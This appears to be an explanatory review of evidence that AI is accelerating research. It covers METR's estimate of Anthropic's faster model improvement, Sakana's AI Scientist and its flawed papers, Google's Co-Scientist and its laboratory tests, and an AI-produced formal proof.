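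The size of the speed-up also depends on how progress is measured. When people optimise a program, the easy improvements usually come first and later ones take longer. Fable 5 users could therefore reach the same result in almost half the time but still finish the eight hours with a script that was only slightly faster. The pilot also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical score, and agents already do best on this kind of research work.

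### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's results over time to see whether the whole company's research was moving faster, which timing individuals can't show. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reported that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR conducted about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

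The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that evidence from unreleased internal models rules out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. He notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that interpretation.

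The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

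METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

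Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but the missing material includes its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Even METR's staff, who saw the evidence, thought much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

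METR said in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate at which models improve requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

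Cotra starts from the fact that models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better methods. Suppose compute contributes c to the normal yearly gain and methods contribute m. If the growth of compute stays the same, doubling the total gain requires methods to contribute c + 2m, which is 2 + c/m times their normal contribution. That is 2.5 times if compute normally contributes half as much as methods, and three times if they contribute equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

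If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better methods, and only labour increases, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

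This calculation assumes that AI sped up progress by speeding up researchers. If part of the acceleration came from a few unusually good ideas, or from more computing power for experiments, the implied uplift would be smaller. The index also measures well-specified tasks, and the models may not have improved as quickly on work that requires judgement. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate, but this is weak support because METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own speed.

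Kwa gets a lower estimate, about 2.5 to 2.8, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His main assumption is that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

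## Systems built to do research: Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist

An AI scientist system is a set of cooperating agents that takes a research project from an idea to a result or a paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in August 2024. It works on machine learning, where whole experiments can run on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the system's cost at $10 to $15 per paper.

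### From an idea to a paper

A person first gives the system one or two example ideas and a template, which contains working code for a small experiment (such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare), code for plots and an empty paper layout. A language model then proposes new ideas, writes an experimental plan for each, and scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, it searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that look too close to existing work.

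Aider, a coding assistant, edits the template to carry out the plan. If the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and can retry up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and plans the next one, for up to five rounds. It then draws the figures and writes the paper section by section, with instructions to use only real results. The system adds references after up to 20 rounds of literature search. An automated reviewer then scores the paper using the NeurIPS guidelines. The scores are meant to guide the next ideas, but to save time, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas in their experiments without waiting for the scores.

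In a run of the AI Scientist on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 51 ideas into 38 papers and GPT-4o turned 51 into 16. The automated reviewer gave Claude's papers an average score of 3.8, while human reviewers give papers accepted at NeurIPS about 6 on average.

Lu and colleagues examined one of the diffusion papers closely. Its method split the model's network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The numbers in the main results table matched the experiment logs, and the generated samples improved. But a coding mistake cancelled a step that was supposed to bring out the detail by enlarging the input. The paper also named the wrong graphics chips and described a 3.3% worsening in one score as an improvement.

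Lu and colleagues suspect that the method worked for a different reason from the one given in the system's paper. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it succeeds. The automated reviewer caught only part of the problem, and a human supervisor would have needed some knowledge of diffusion models to catch the rest.

### An outside test

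Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the 2024 system on a topic they chose, reducing the energy use of recommender systems. They supplied two ideas and the system proposed ten more. It marked all 12 as novel, although several were well known. Semantic Scholar already listed papers on one of them, e-fold cross-validation, under that exact name.

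Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to test four settings but used the same one throughout, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejection of the AI papers is weak evidence about their quality.

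Even so, Beel and colleagues estimate that the system is 3 to 11 times as fast as a person. The seven papers took 25 hours of human work, excluding installation, or about 3.5 hours each. The researchers guess that a person would need 10 to 40 hours to produce something similar, though they expect reputable conferences to reject the papers. Writing the template took 15 of the 25 hours, so the time per paper depends heavily on how many papers share a template.

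Their test used one dataset, one template and GPT-4o, which had done much worse than Claude in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But Sakana AI has since acknowledged many of the faults, listing naive ideas, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the system's limitations. Both groups expect better models to fix much of this.

### Version 2 and the peer-review experiment

The system described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer needs a template and can start from a broad topic and write its own code. It replaces the old sequence of edits with a tree search, in which each node is an experiment script with its results. The system runs several scripts at once and marks any that crash or produce unclear figures as buggy. It then tries to repair some of these and improve the most promising of the others. A language model picks the best script to carry forward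 through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.

The team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance.

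People chose which papers to submit but didn't edit them. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team picked three, ran each several times, and submitted the best resulting paper for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and left how often it does so for later work.

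*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) adds that the people making the selection considered whether the code correctly implemented the idea. This kind of check is a large part of a supervisor's job, so the experiment doesn't show that the system can work without one.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so one acceptance out of three is a low bar. Three papers that each had an independent 70% chance would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time. They would get at most one 22% of the time, so the two rejections don't show that the papers were worse than average. The workshop also specialised in negative and unexpected results, which suits a system whose ideas often fail.

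The accepted paper tested whether an extra training penalty would help a network deal with new combinations of familiar parts, and found no significant benefit. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted more justification for the method and a wider range of experiments. The team examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could make the results unreliable. The team judged that this paper was good enough for a workshop but that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

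### Measuring quality with an automated reviewer

Three papers are too few to show whether the system is improving, so Lu and colleagues used a new version of the automated reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. They tested it on real conference submissions, including some from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. On the 2025 submissions, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often it accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, although on different papers.

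The automated reviewer and human reviewers scored equally but made opposite errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. Human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, 10 of which deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 5 good and 15 bad. Automated review would lose fewer good papers, but it would leave a supervisor with about 55 papers to read instead of 20.

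By this reviewer's scores, the AI Scientist's papers improved steadily with newer underlying models, from GPT-4 to the models of mid-2025, and also when the tree search ran more experiments. With the newest of these models, the average paper approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. The upward trend is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from better research rather than better writing. Much stronger models have appeared since, but when Kirgis and colleagues tested one of them, human specialists still clearly rejected both papers.

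### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist covers fewer stages of research than the AI Scientist. It proposes hypotheses and experiments, and scientists decide which to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents running on Google's Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add ideas or criticism along the way. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them using web search, and a third compares them in simulated scientific debates. Other agents rewrite hypotheses, measure how similar they are, and look for patterns in which ones win the debates. These patterns guide the next round.

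The debates form a tournament with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the expected score for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Suppose every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and a match can change a rating by at most 32. A and B are equal, so E is 0.5. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. A then meets C, which still has 1,200 points. E is now 0.52, so another win adds about 15 points and A finishes on 1,231.

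Suppose that hypotheses A, B and C each propose a different drug for leukaemia, and none of the drugs works. A still finishes with a rating of 1,231 if the model judging the debates rates its argument the most convincing. Elo ratings depend only on which hypotheses beat which, so they can rank a set of false hypotheses just as easily as a set of true ones.

Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, a judging model's ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer the system worked. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, the judging model ended up rating Co-Scientist's hypotheses higher than those of other models and the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals.

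Human experts showed a much weaker preference. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Experts rated the novelty of its outputs at 3.64 out of 5 and their impact at 3.09. Gottweis and colleagues describe these ratings as subjective and not as ground truth.

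### What the laboratories found

In one test, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the 30 highest-ranked proposals and chose five drugs to test in the laboratory, where three killed leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues report that some drugs and combinations worked at doses that would be realistic in patients. But many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and later fail in people. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against mistaking a hypothesis that laboratories can act on for a broader discovery. The success rate also reflects the specialists' judgement, so isolating Co-Scientist's contribution would require comparing its suggestions with drugs that specialists chose without it.

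The liver fibrosis test included a small comparison of this kind. Fibrosis is scarring that can follow long-term liver damage. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew miniature liver tissues from human stem cells, triggered scarring, and tested which drugs prevented it. Experts had picked three of Co-Scientist's 15 highest-ranked proposals, each aimed at a different protein that helps control gene activity. Gary Peltz, one of the study's scientists, chose two more targets from the literature.

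Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. A drug against the third, DNMT1, didn't reduce it and was toxic. Neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets worked. This is encouraging, but five targets is a very small sample. If Co-Scientist were no better than Peltz at picking targets and two of the five worked, both would be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time by chance.

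The best-known success was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. In tests on tissue in a dish, it reduced one effect of the scarring trigger, a change in how cells package their DNA, by 91%. This does not mean that scarring fell by 91%.

It is less clear whether the idea was new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics argued in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* that all the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic. Google DeepMind (2026) stresses that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis. Both claims can be true of the same drug. Finding a neglected lead in a huge literature can save a laboratory a lot of time, but it is not the same as proposing a new idea.

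The antimicrobial resistance test raised a similar question. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus-like shells, and they wanted to know how the same pieces had spread to so many bacterial species. Their experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and can then enter different hosts. The team hadn't yet published this finding when it put the question to Co-Scientist, which proposed the same explanation. Penadés told Imperial College London that the team had deliberately chosen a question it had already explored.

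A strength of the design is that the laboratory had found the answer before the AI's argument could sway anyone. But Co-Scientist had the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The team hadn't realised in 2023 that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has acknowledged that all the necessary information was already in print, and credits the system with putting it together. The researchers had also thought about the topic for more than ten years, so Co-Scientist started from a well-chosen question.

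None of these tests gives an overall failure rate. Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory results for three applications, although people had entered at least 203 research goals by February 2025. A figure caption in their paper describes all the hypotheses as "verified" in laboratory experiments, which can only mean tested, since the DNMT1 drug and two of the five leukaemia drugs failed. They present the three cases as evidence of Co-Scientist's potential, which a few successes can show, but estimating its effect on productivity would require counting all the hypotheses that laboratories tried.

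That count matters because laboratory tests are slow and expensive. Suppose a laboratory can test ten drugs a year and one in ten normally works. If an AI system raises the success rate to three in ten, the laboratory finds three times as many useful drugs from the same number of tests. If the system only supplies more candidates with the same success rate, the laboratory gains almost nothing. Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that it would begin opening Co-Scientist to more researchers, whose results could help show whether it raises the success rate or only supplies more candidates.

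### Results that a program can check

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a program can check a finished proof. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

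A formally checked proof of a conjecture is much stronger evidence of research ability than a workshop acceptance or a high Elo rating. The proof is correct regardless of how many attempts failed first or how well it is written. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to check the argument for errors.

Mathematicians had chosen the question decades earlier, though, so the proof shows what AI can do with a well-specified problem but not whether it can choose one. One proof also cannot show that discoveries are arriving faster overall. Showing that would require counting comparable results from before and after AI systems began to contribute.
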